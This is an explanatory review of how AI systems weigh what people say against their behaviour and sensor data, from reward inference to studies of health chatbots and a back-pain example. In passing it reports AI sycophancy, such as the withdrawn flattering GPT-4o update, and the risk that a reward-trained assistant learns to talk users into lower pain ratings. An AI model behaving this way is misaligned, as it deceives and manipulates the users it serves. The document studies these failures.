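P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option represents, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

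The system then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If several choices are independent once the reward function is fixed, it multiplies their probabilities together. A statement also counts as a choice, since the person could have said something else. The framework therefore gives words no special authority, and how much they count depends largely on β, which can differ for each kind of feedback and does a similar job to precision weighting.

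Jeon and colleagues were writing about robots, but the formula can also describe the choices of someone with a bad back. Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to its user being comfortable or in severe pain, and can see whether the user walks to work or stays at home. In its model, walking to work is worth 2 points more than staying at home to a comfortable person, and 1 point less to a person in severe pain. If β is 1, a comfortable person would walk with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and a person in severe pain with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1), or 27%. Seeing the user walk to work once would lower the assistant's estimate of the chance of severe pain from 50% to 23% (0.27/(0.27 + 0.88)). If β were 3, the same observation would lower it to 5%, because a β that high implies that people rarely act against their own interests.

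### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose the user is in severe pain, but has no sick pay and would lose their job by staying at home. They walk to work five days in a row. With β at 1, the assistant multiplies the evidence from the five walks and calculates only a 0.3% chance of severe pain.

The user then reports severe pain. If the assistant assumes that 90% of people in severe pain and 5% of comfortable people would say this, its estimate rises only to 5%. It would have reached a very different conclusion from the same evidence if it had known about the job and that losing it would make staying at home 4 points worse.

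| Evidence | Chance of severe pain if the assistant ignores the job | Chance if it includes the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One walk | 23% | 49% |
| Five walks | 0.3% | 44% |
| Five walks and one report of severe pain | 5% | 93% |

More days of data would make the assistant that ignored the job even more confident in its error, because it counts each walk as fresh evidence even though the same mistaken assumption affects its reading of every walk.

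The assistant could also be wrong about which options the user had. If the user couldn't stay at home, they would have walked no matter how their back felt, so the walks should leave the estimate at 50%. A forum post, *Introduction to Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describes this kind of error as a mismatch between the choices a person really had and the choices the robot assumes they had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found that some of these mismatches do no harm on average, while others lead a robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

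Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone, however long an assistant observes it, can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. The formula above shows part of the problem. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the system can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Reversing the signs of β and every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged, although the result describes someone who reliably picks what is worst for them. That description is implausible, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the data.

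What people say can supply some of this missing knowledge. "I can't afford to miss a shift" would correct the assistant's reading of all five walks, even though it isn't a pain rating. Jeon and colleagues also describe how a robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, based on how much it expects to learn from each. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later. Even with the right model, a sixth walk would lower the assistant's estimate only from 44% to 43%. Asking why the user keeps walking could teach it far more.

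### Learning from several kinds of feedback at once

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, most of which involved moving robots or driving cars. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which score a whole class of situations), and comparisons between such classes.

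A program generated all of this feedback using the true reward function and expert controllers. The two kinds based on descriptions generally worked best, and descriptions also held up well when the researchers added errors. But the comparison favours descriptions, because the program sorted behaviour into 10,000 clusters and gave each one its average true reward. A person would struggle to provide anything similar.

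Combining the six kinds of feedback had mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the models' predictions. The average matched the best single kind in a task with a running robot, but was no better than a typical one in a task with a two-legged walker.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward-rational idea more directly. It looks for a single reward function that would explain all the feedback, using a separate formula for how people produce each kind. For example, it assumes that someone becomes more likely to stop a robot as its mistakes add up. The feedback, again all simulated, consisted of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops.

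On a small grid, the system had to learn which squares were good or bad from several kinds of feedback. Demonstrations clearly showed the value of squares along the expert's path but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could lead the system to overrate squares that the robot often passed through. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, and stops mainly showed what to avoid.

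Using all four kinds of feedback together gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six environments. The combined system had more feedback in total, so Baur and colleagues also compared systems given equal amounts. Combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the more complex control tasks, but on the small grids one informative kind often did better than a mixture.

They then tested what happened when feedback was less reliable than the system assumed. On two of the grids, the combined system kept at least 90% of its usual performance when the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were unreliable, while a system that relied on just one kind of feedback could fall to 10%. Unreliable demonstrations lowered the combined system's performance far more, to 38% of its usual level on one grid and 50% on the other, which was about as bad as when all four kinds of feedback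 were unreliable.

On these grids, the system had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and only one demonstration. If it trusted the demonstration too much, that single piece of behaviour could outweigh hundreds of other responses, much as the user's walks outweighed their report. The researchers chose the size and type of the errors, though, so their results can't show how often real people's actions would mislead such a system.

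### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which EEG can detect. This signal is an attractive source of feedback because people don't have to press a button or even decide to respond.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used people's brain responses to a robot's errors to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past four obstacles. The EEG recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot that sometimes did something unexpected. The researchers trained a program to tell from two seconds of EEG whether a person had seen an error or a correct action, then tested it on people whose data it had not learned from. It was right 70 to 90% of the time for most of them,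 but only slightly better than chance for some.

As the arm practised, the program estimated the probability p that a brain recording showed an error response. The arm received a reward of 1 − p, along with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, it completed the task in 39% of attempts. An arm with a detailed, hand-designed reward succeeded in 54%, and one that learned only from successes and collisions never succeeded. Success rates varied widely between runs, but the imperfect brain signal seemed to help the arm learn.

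However, the 12 people had never seen this arm. Kim and colleagues replayed the old recordings as if the people were responding to its movements. So the experiment shows that a controller can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that the signal revealed what anyone thought of the arm's path.

A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied the weight given to the brain signal. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the signal, 37% at a weight of 0.3, and 14% at 0.5, the highest weight. At 0.5 it also had the fewest collisions on average, and the researchers suspect that it had become too cautious to finish the task. In the first study, by contrast, the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best. The two studies calculated the reward differently and their results were noisy, so developers can't simply copy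 a weight from either one.

Detecting that someone has noticed an error is also very different from measuring their wellbeing. The program learned from labels for whether the robot had made a mistake, so even a perfect version would only identify mistakes. It couldn't distinguish a trivial mistake from one that ruined someone's day. It would also miss unhappiness that arose without a mistake, such as when the robot flawlessly handed someone a drink they didn't want, or when their back had ached since the morning.

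### Engagement and stated preference

Social media companies face the conflict between words and behaviour on a much larger scale. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will click, reply or keep watching, which treats engagement as a revealed preference. By that standard, Twitter's engagement ranking worked, since people in the company's own randomised experiments spent more time on the site with it than with a chronological feed.

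In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

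The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). The study controlled for which accounts people followed, so their own choice of angry accounts can't explain the difference. Reading the selected tweets made people feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose, even though it was supposed to predict what would interest them.

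The researchers also built a feed from the tweets people said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but potentially more content that matched people's existing views. A platform that followed stated preferences could therefore make users happier with their feeds while exposing them to less disagreement.

### Using an explicit response as an anchor

Most users never fill in a survey about their feeds, so a platform must learn mainly from behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) proposed using one explicit response as an "anchor" for interpreting all the other signals. They tested the method on Twitter notifications, which had a "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification.

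A simplified example shows how designers can use presses of one button to interpret other behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people receive a notification, and the designers assume that half of them value it and that only those who don't value it press the button. If 50 people press it, that is 10% of the 500 who don't value the notification. Now suppose 200 people linger on the notification and 4 of them press the button. If 10% of the people who linger without valuing it also press the button, there must be 40 such people. The other 160 value it, so someone who lingers has an 80% chance of valuing the notification.

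The real model used data from millions of users and many kinds of behaviour. It started with an assumed 50% chance that a user valued a notification and raised this to 65% if they clicked on it, 77% if they watched a video and 93% if they replied.

An earlier version of the model had treated clicking as a bad sign, estimating only a 32% chance that a clicked notification was valuable. People often opened a notification to find out what it was, then pressed "See less often", so clicks and presses tended to occur together. Once the researchers built this habit into the model, the estimate rose to 65%. As with the walks to work, the inference drawn from the same behaviour changed once the system had a better account of why people did it.

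The method still fails if people who dislike something don't press the button. Some may linger on a post that infuriates them and write a long�reply without asking to see fewer like it, and the model would count this as strong evidence that they valued the post. Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its estimates looked reasonable, for example by checking that a reply counted for more than a click. They also suggest testing its estimates against survey answers.

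The anchor does much the same job as self-report in pain research. The system uses the explicit response to learn what the behaviour means, rather than choosing between the two. An assistant could likewise compare a user's step counts with their pain ratings over several months. It might learn that this user walks less on days when the pain is worse, or that their walking is unrelated to their pain.

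### Noise and gaming

Platforms also have to decide how much each behaviour should count. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, considered how well a behaviour indicates value, how noisy the predictions of it are, and how easily publishers can manipulate it. In their model, the best weight for users is proportional to the first divided by the second:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

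Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take an action, such as a like or a click, on an item they value than on one they don't. Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, while clicks have 0.2 and 0.05. The ratio of value-faithfulness to variance is 2 for likes and 4 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight, even though a like is better evidence of value. Clicks may have lower variance because a platform usually has far more data on them and can predict them more accurately.

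The researchers tested this on data from about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed value, and scored every other reaction by how closely it correlated with "love". Weights that allowed for noise produced more of this value than weights that ignored it, and more than Facebook's earlier weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. "Love" is a debatable measure of value, since people can love a false story. The new weights also reduced misinformation, which is more persuasive evidence because independent fact-checkers had judged which stories were false.

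In this model, how easily publishers can manipulate clicks doesn't affect which weights are best for users. Two publishers compete for one reader, and each can attract clicks with a misleading headline. Both can do this equally easily, so they put in the same effort, and the ranking ends up the same as if neither had tried. This result depends on the publishers being equally able to manipulate clicks, and on their efforts not changing what readers get. Real publishers do change their content. According to leaked Facebook documents, political parties in Europe felt that a change to the platform's ranking had forced them into more negative messages.

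People can also game bodily signals. Whether a sensor is harder to fool than a questionnaire depends on who would gain from fooling it. If an insurer gave discounts for daily steps, a customer could strap the tracker to a dog. A claimant whose payments would be cut for walking too much could leave the tracker on a table.

An AI assistant could learn to manipulate both self-reports and sensor readings, so replacing one with the other would not remove the problem. If developers rewarded it whenever users reported less pain, it might learn to talk users into giving lower numbers. If they rewarded it when users had a slow pulse, it might learn to advise them to lie down all day, which could make a bad back worse.

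### What people say they would do

Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because people often don't do what they say they will, a discrepancy known as hypothetical bias. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a large American survey. In 2016, the survey asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and how likely if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. What people had done by 2018 suggested a smaller effect.

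Méango and colleagues still use the stated answers, to find out how people differ. Suppose one job-seeker says there is a 90% chance they would accept each of several jobs, while another says 90% for the well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest. Both may exaggerate their willingness to work, but the second cares more about pay. Researchers can then compare the actual choices of people who gave similar answers. This assumes that whatever shapes people's answers, such as caution or a taste for leisure, also shapes their decisions. Applied to the retirement data, the method gave results close to those from actual choices alone.

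Actual choices are the right ground truth for predicting how many people will stop working, but they are a worse guide to what would be good for those people. Some may have said truthfully that they would want to stop if their health failed, then kept working because they needed the money. An economist forecasting employment would count their answers as biased, but an assistant concerned with their wellbeing should take them seriously.

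### Approval in the moment and later regret

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is a form of self-report, but people usually give it before they know how the advice will turn out.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common.

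Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. But ratings fell below the usual level where there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent a message it had written for them. Some of these users expressed regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they hadn't discovered the beliefs were false.

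This suggests that approval in the moment can differ from later judgement, but it doesn't test this directly, because the researchers compared different conversations and didn't ask the same people to rate the same advice twice. They could also see regret only if a user mentioned it to Claude. Someone who lost a friend after sending a message, but never told Claude, would not have been counted as a bad outcome.

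Developers can make the problem worse by training on these ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

The colonoscopy studies gave more weight to people's immediate ratings than to their memories, because the question was how much the procedure hurt at the time. But the value of advice depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the user with the bad back asks whether they can skip physiotherapy, and the assistant agrees. A thumbs-up that afternoon is good evidence that they liked the answer, but the assistant would have to ask again some weeks later to find out whether it helped them.

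## What AI assistants do when a user and a sensor disagree

Developers of AI assistants usually put the user's statements and the sensor data into a language model's prompt as text, and the model's training determines how much each affects the answer. Few assistants use an explicit formula to weigh the two, so an assistant can rely more on one source without anybody having decided that it should.

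### Four models and 252 conflicts

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested whether language models follow the user or the sensor when the two disagree. They used four models that anyone can download, with 4 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They built 252 cases in which a user's statement contradicted sensor data. For example, a user claimed to be sitting while the motion readings were typical of walking. In each case, the model had to pick one of four answers, of which one matched the sensor, one matched the user and two matched neither.

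In 144 cases, the sensor data was a list of raw motion figures, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801. Another 48 cases used a log of smart-home events, such as a kitchen motion sensor switching on. The other 60 used plainly labelled health indicators with the user's normal values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 for someone whose usual rate was 65. The table shows the range across the four models.

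| Sensor data | Followed the user | Followed the sensor | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw motion figures | 90–100% | 0–2% | 0–9% |
| Smart-home event log | 63–92% | 8–38% | 0–6% |
| Labelled health indicators | 0–15% | 5–55% | 30–83% |

When given raw motion figures, the models almost always followed the user, and the largest model was no better than the smallest. With labelled health indicators, this tendency disappeared or reversed. The largest model, Qwen3-35B, followed the sensor in 52% of those cases and the user in 10%. Llama-3.1-8B matched neither source in 83% of them. Random guessing would match neither about half the time, so Llama's low rate of following the user doesn't show that it weighed the evidence well.

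### Why the numbers had so little effect

Zhang and colleagues blame the format of the data. A language model converts its prompt into an internal state, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the model has to answer A, B, C or D, only movement in a few directions can change its choice. The researchers added the sensor data or the user's statement to the prompt and calculated how much of the arrow's movement was in those directions:

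ratio = movement that can affect the answer / total movement

The ratio is the arrow's movement in directions that affect the answer, divided by its total movement. If a statement moved the arrow 3 units in those directions and 4 units at right angles to them, the total movement would be 5 units and the ratio 0.6. The average ratios were 0.03 to 0.08 for raw motion figures and 0.07 to 0.17 for users' statements. A random movement would score about 0.03 in the models with the most dimensions. The motion figures changed the models' internal states but hardly moved them towards any answer.

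In another experiment, the researchers pushed the arrow directly from the user's answer towards the sensor's. This corrected 80% of the wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size corrected none. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction. The experiment confirms that those directions control the answer, but not that the data's format kept the readings from affecting it.

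Better evidence comes from cases where the user said nothing and the models had sensor data alone. Their accuracy was only 29 to 41%, when guessing would give 25%. Weakening the user's influence on two of the models raised their accuracy on raw motion figures from almost zero to between 22 and 28%, about the same as guessing. So the models mostly seem to have followed the user because they couldn't interpret the motion figures.

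Another possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update was an example. Zhang and colleagues think sycophancy played a smaller part. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions or please users, still followed the user in about 90% of the motion cases, which is good evidence that sycophancy isn't necessary for the effect. The researchers didn't compare trained and untrained versions of the same model, so their results don't show how much sycophancy added in the other three models.

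Accepting a user's report of back pain isn't sycophantic in itself, because the user is the best source on how their back feels. An assistant would be sycophantic if it accepted the user's view that the pain can't be serious because they are young, or that a week in bed will cure it.

The study's main weakness as a test of assistants is that it defines the sensor as correct. This works for "Am I walking?", which is about the world, but much less well for "Am I well?", which is partly about experience. Someone with a raised heart rate and a bad night's sleep may feel fine, and a model that tells them they feel unwell is wrong, even if its answer is scored as correct on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They write that self-report is the most valid source for pain, fatigue and comfort, and recommend that designers decide openly which source takes priority for each use.

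The opening case is also more like the health cases than the motion cases, because "9,000 steps" is a labelled figure that a model can easily read. An assistant given this figure might be more likely to trust the watch too much than too little.

### Commercial health assistants

Commercial assistants use larger models than these, and their developers can avoid giving them raw readings. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Fitbit feature that identifies the measurement, period and statistic a user is asking about, such as average heart rate last week. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect wearables, health apps and medical records (Goldman, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026).

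The best-known test of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), examined how urgently it told people to seek care. The test used 30 medical scenarios, each written in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. In cases with one right answer, adding the findings raised the share of correct recommendations from 55% to 78%. Most of the improvement came from minor illnesses, where ChatGPT Health unnecessarily sent 95% of patients to a doctor without the findings and 34% with them.

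The findings didn't help in emergencies. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 47% of emergency responses without the findings and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In an asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The opposite happened in the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario contained only what the patient said, but in none when it also contained normal blood tests. Blood tests can't show whether someone might act on suicidal thoughts, so normal results should not have changed the response. The tests may not have been the only reason the banner disappeared, since it was inconsistent in general and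 appeared for only four of the 14 versions of such cases tested.

The format of the questions affects these results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested several leading models on 17 scenarios, presented both in an exam format and as ordinary messages from patients, and attributed part of the measured failure to the format. Format also affects the results from Zhang's four-option questions, because an assistant in normal use can say that it is unsure or ask for more information.

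Newer models may also do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was too slow in 8% of high-risk responses, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1. The questions differed from Ramaswamy's, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. Neither study tested a conflict between a user's account of their own feelings and a reading from their watch.

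A newspaper columnist's experience suggests that assistants can rely too heavily on a watch. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), he describes asking ChatGPT Health to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, although his doctor considered his risk of a heart attack very low. The grade relied largely on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body could use during exercise, which independent researchers have found can be an average of 13% too low. ChatGPT Health also overlooked that his recorded resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch. When he repeated the question, the grade ranged from F to B. Claude's grades ranged from C to B−. This was one man's test of an early version, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the variation.

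Assistants can also misreport what a device recorded. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), two physicians compared sleep advice from several systems with the wearable records it was based on, without knowing which system had written which advice. On average, they rated the accuracy of statements about the data at 3.8 for ChatGPT Health and 4.8 for the researchers' own small model. A user who disagrees with an assistant may therefore be disagreeing with its mistake rather than with the sensor.

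Even when a model describes sensor data correctly, it may invent a cause. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain unusual days in data from American college students, such as days with much less activity than normal. Across 14,922 explanations, the models routinely added causes the data couldn't support, including stress, fatigue and social withdrawal. Giving them more data didn't reliably help, and telling them to stay within the evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The models were small, including GPT-5-nano, so larger ones may do this less. In the opening case, the same error would be to say "you're stressed, so the pain feels worse", which would reconcile the pain rating of 8 with the step count but has no support in the data.

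Developers' published rules only partly address disagreements between users and sensors. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, tells models not to change their position merely to agree with a user. It also says that tool output has no authority by default. This means a model shouldn't obey instructions hidden in that output, but it doesn't require the model to disbelieve a step count. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) also warns against sycophancy and asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions. It allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. Neither document settles whether a watch deserves similar trust when the question is how someone's back feels.

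### Stress scores and sleep trackers

Even an assistant that read every figure correctly would often have weak evidence about how the user felt. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues gave Garmin watches to about 800 students in the Netherlands, who reported their stress and tiredness several times a day for three months. For most students, the watch's stress score had little or no relation to the stress they reported. The match was somewhat better for tiredness and best for sleep.

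Garmin calculates its stress score mainly from heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats. The score reflects how activated the body is, which depends on many things besides worry. Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* that sprinting, a tense presentation and laughing with friends can cause the same rise in heart rate. When seven students labelled events in their own data for the study, mindfulness exercises tended to go with lower heart rate variability, which wearables usually interpret as more stress. Seven students are too few to say much about mindfulness, but their labels show why an assistant would need to know what someone was doing before interpreting the score.

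The students' reports could also have been wrong, since people may not notice that they are tense. But the study compared bodily activation with felt stress, which are different things, so both can be right even when they don't match. An assistant that told a student who felt calm that they were stressed would be treating bodily activation as a measurement of felt stress.

Sensors are better suited to sleep, because "I was awake for two hours" is mostly a claim about a measurable physical state. A laboratory can check it with polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity through the night. Chinoy and colleagues (2021) compared seven consumer sleep trackers with polysomnography in 34 healthy young adults. The trackers correctly identified at least 93% of the time people spent asleep, but only 18 to 54% of the time they spent awake, because a person lying still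 produces similar readings whether awake or asleep.

If someone spends eight hours in bed and is awake for two of them, a tracker with those rates would detect only 22 to 65 of the 120 waking minutes. It could then give a good score to a person who correctly remembers sleeping badly. People make errors too, and those with insomnia often underestimate how long they slept. So a disagreement about how long someone slept doesn't show which source is wrong, and no tracker can establish whether a person feels rested.

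### When a reading changes the next report

An assistant may influence how people feel by telling them what a sensor found. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (2014), Draganich and Erdal attached sensors to students and told them that the readings showed how much REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, they had got the night before. The equipment couldn't measure this, and the researchers invented the figures. They told some students that their REM sleep was above average, at 28.7% of the night, and others that it was below average, at 16.2%.

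Students who believed they had slept well because of a false reading did better on tests of adding numbers they heard in quick succession and listing words that began with a given letter. Their own earlier ratings of their sleep did not predict these scores. The false reading made no clear difference to two other tests, so the effect may be limited to some kinds of task.

Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist device and randomly assigned them to receive good or bad news about their sleep, regardless of what the device had recorded. The bad news led people to report feeling less alert and more sleepy during the day.

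These experiments reveal a problem for an assistant that learns from a user's reports. Suppose a user would have rated their tiredness 4 out of 10, but sees a poor sleep score and reports a 6. The report now agrees more closely with the score, so the assistant may conclude that the score measures this user's tiredness well, even though the score influenced the report. If this happened every morning, the tracker would seem more accurate even though the sensor had not improved. The simplest precaution is to ask for the rating before showing the score.

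Telling people about a reading can also be useful, particularly when it reveals a danger they can't feel. But the assistant should then treat their next report as partly a response to being told.

### A chatbot that remembers the body

In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot uses such data over four weeks. They recruited 60 adults from a university community, most of them with moderate stress. All of them talked to a chatbot that remembered past conversations. Half also wore an Oura ring, which tracks sleep, heart rate and activity, and their chatbot, called MEM-STRESS, could refer to the data. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1-mini and suggested techniques for coping with stress. Each participant had up to 13 conversations.

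In MEM-STRESS, a program compared each of the ring's roughly 160 daily measurements with the person's own average and described the change in words, such as how much sleep had decreased. The language model then wrote a cautious interpretation of these descriptions, without receiving the kind of raw figures on which Zhang's models failed. The researchers also gave the chatbot an explicit rule, of the kind Zhang and colleagues call for, to prioritise the person's account when it differed from the data.

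Participants rated their moods before each conversation, so the chatbot couldn't influence those ratings by mentioning that day's data first. They also filled in a stress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. The average score fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the MEM-STRESS group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The researchers estimated that stress fell 2.3 points more with MEM-STRESS over 12 conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less).

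The study's design makes even that difference hard to interpret. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the MEM-STRESS group started with higher scores, which tend to fall without any intervention. Only that group wore rings, so any benefit could have come from the ring and its app instead of the conversations.

The effect on people's opinions was clearer. When asked for feedback, 44% of the MEM-STRESS group praised how well the responses fitted them, compared with 14% of the other group, but they didn't rate the recommendations as better. One participant said the ring had helped them realise that they could be stressed without noticing. That may have been a real discovery, but we would also expect someone to say this if the readings had changed how they thought about their feelings.

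Almost half of the MEM-STRESS group reported problems with the sensor or tracking, such as runs recorded as swimming. The chatbot wrongly told one participant that their sleep had been bad, although they had slept well and the ring's app had given the night a high score. In another conversation, the chatbot linked a participant's low mood to signs of stress and poor recovery in the data. The participant said they had put their energy into travelling with their partner instead of work, which also explained a rise in their activity.

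Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should present a reading as "a question, not a verdict". It should ask how the reading relates to what the person has said, store the answer with the data, and let the person's experience override the reading. This is sensible advice, and the travel example shows how a user's explanation can improve the data. But the study didn't compare a chatbot that asked questions with one that gave verdicts, so it doesn't show how much difference the wording makes.

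### People who check devices against their bodies

Many people already treat sensor readings as provisional. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearing Trust*, interviewed 31 people aged 61 to 76 in China who used health wearables. Some judged a device by its price, its brand or how often the screen changed. Over time, they also compared its readings with how they felt. One participant might ignore a poor sleep score after waking refreshed but accept the same score when tired. Another found the readings quite accurate during a run but sometimes a bit strange when sitting.

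This is a reasonable way to learn what a device is good for, but someone who accepts a reading only when it matches their feelings can never learn from it that their feelings have misled them. Meng and colleagues warn that bodily sensations can be delayed or misleading, so agreement between a person and a device can reinforce a mistake.

Users sometimes trust a device over their own symptoms. In *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD*, Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues (2026) had eight people with heart disease keep diaries for a week and then interviewed them. Most preferred their own sensations to the device's numbers. One woman, however, saw that her blood oxygen was still high when she became breathless and decided to sit and relax instead of seeking help. Her decision may have been fine, but a normal oxygen level doesn't rule out a heart attack, so an assistant that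 endorsed her reasoning could put someone else in danger.

People who exercise also complain when software interprets a number without its context. In *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?*, Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,692 Reddit comments about AI summaries on Strava, an app for recording workouts. Runners objected when a summary called an uphill run slower than usual, and another summary congratulated someone recovering from shoulder surgery on a pace that reflected their injury. Reddit commenters may be more annoyed than typical users, and some users, especially beginners, liked the encouragement. Several commenters wanted the software to look for patterns over weeks, such as training that was increasing too fast, and let them interpret individual workouts themselves.

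### Three replies to the user with back pain

The user in the earlier example has back pain of 8 out of 10, and their watch shows a calm heart rate and 9,000 steps. Suppose they also say they plan to spend the rest of the week in bed.

People in severe pain can have a calm pulse and walk a long way, so it would be a mistake for the assistant to reply that the readings look normal and the pain is probably milder than an 8. If the user then answered, "Maybe it's more like a 5," the assistant couldn't tell whether it had corrected a careless rating or talked the user out of an accurate one. A user who felt disbelieved might also report less next time.

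The assistant could instead sympathise, ignore the watch and agree to a week in bed. That would respect the pain rating but be sycophantic about the plan, since long bed rest usually doesn't help ordinary back pain. It would also leave out the step count, which could help the user work out how much activity their back can tolerate.

In the third reply, the assistant would accept the 8 and first ask about symptoms the watch can't detect: new weakness in the legs, numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine. These can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs emergency treatment. If the user has none of these, the assistant could mention that the watch counted 9,000 steps, and ask whether that was a normal day and how the walking affected the pain.

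The answer could change the advice. If walking eased the pain, the user has a good reason not to spend the week in bed. If the pain became severe only after a long shift, shorter walks might be better. If the user normally walks 15,000 steps, then 9,000 may mean the pain is already limiting them. In each case, the assistant could use the step count without lowering the pain rating of 8.

A user who only wants to know whether to lie down for an hour shouldn't have to answer a long list of questions. The assistant should still ask one short question about the warning signs, because missing them could lead to serious harm. If the user reports numbness around the groin, the assistant should tell them to get emergency care, even if their pulse is normal.
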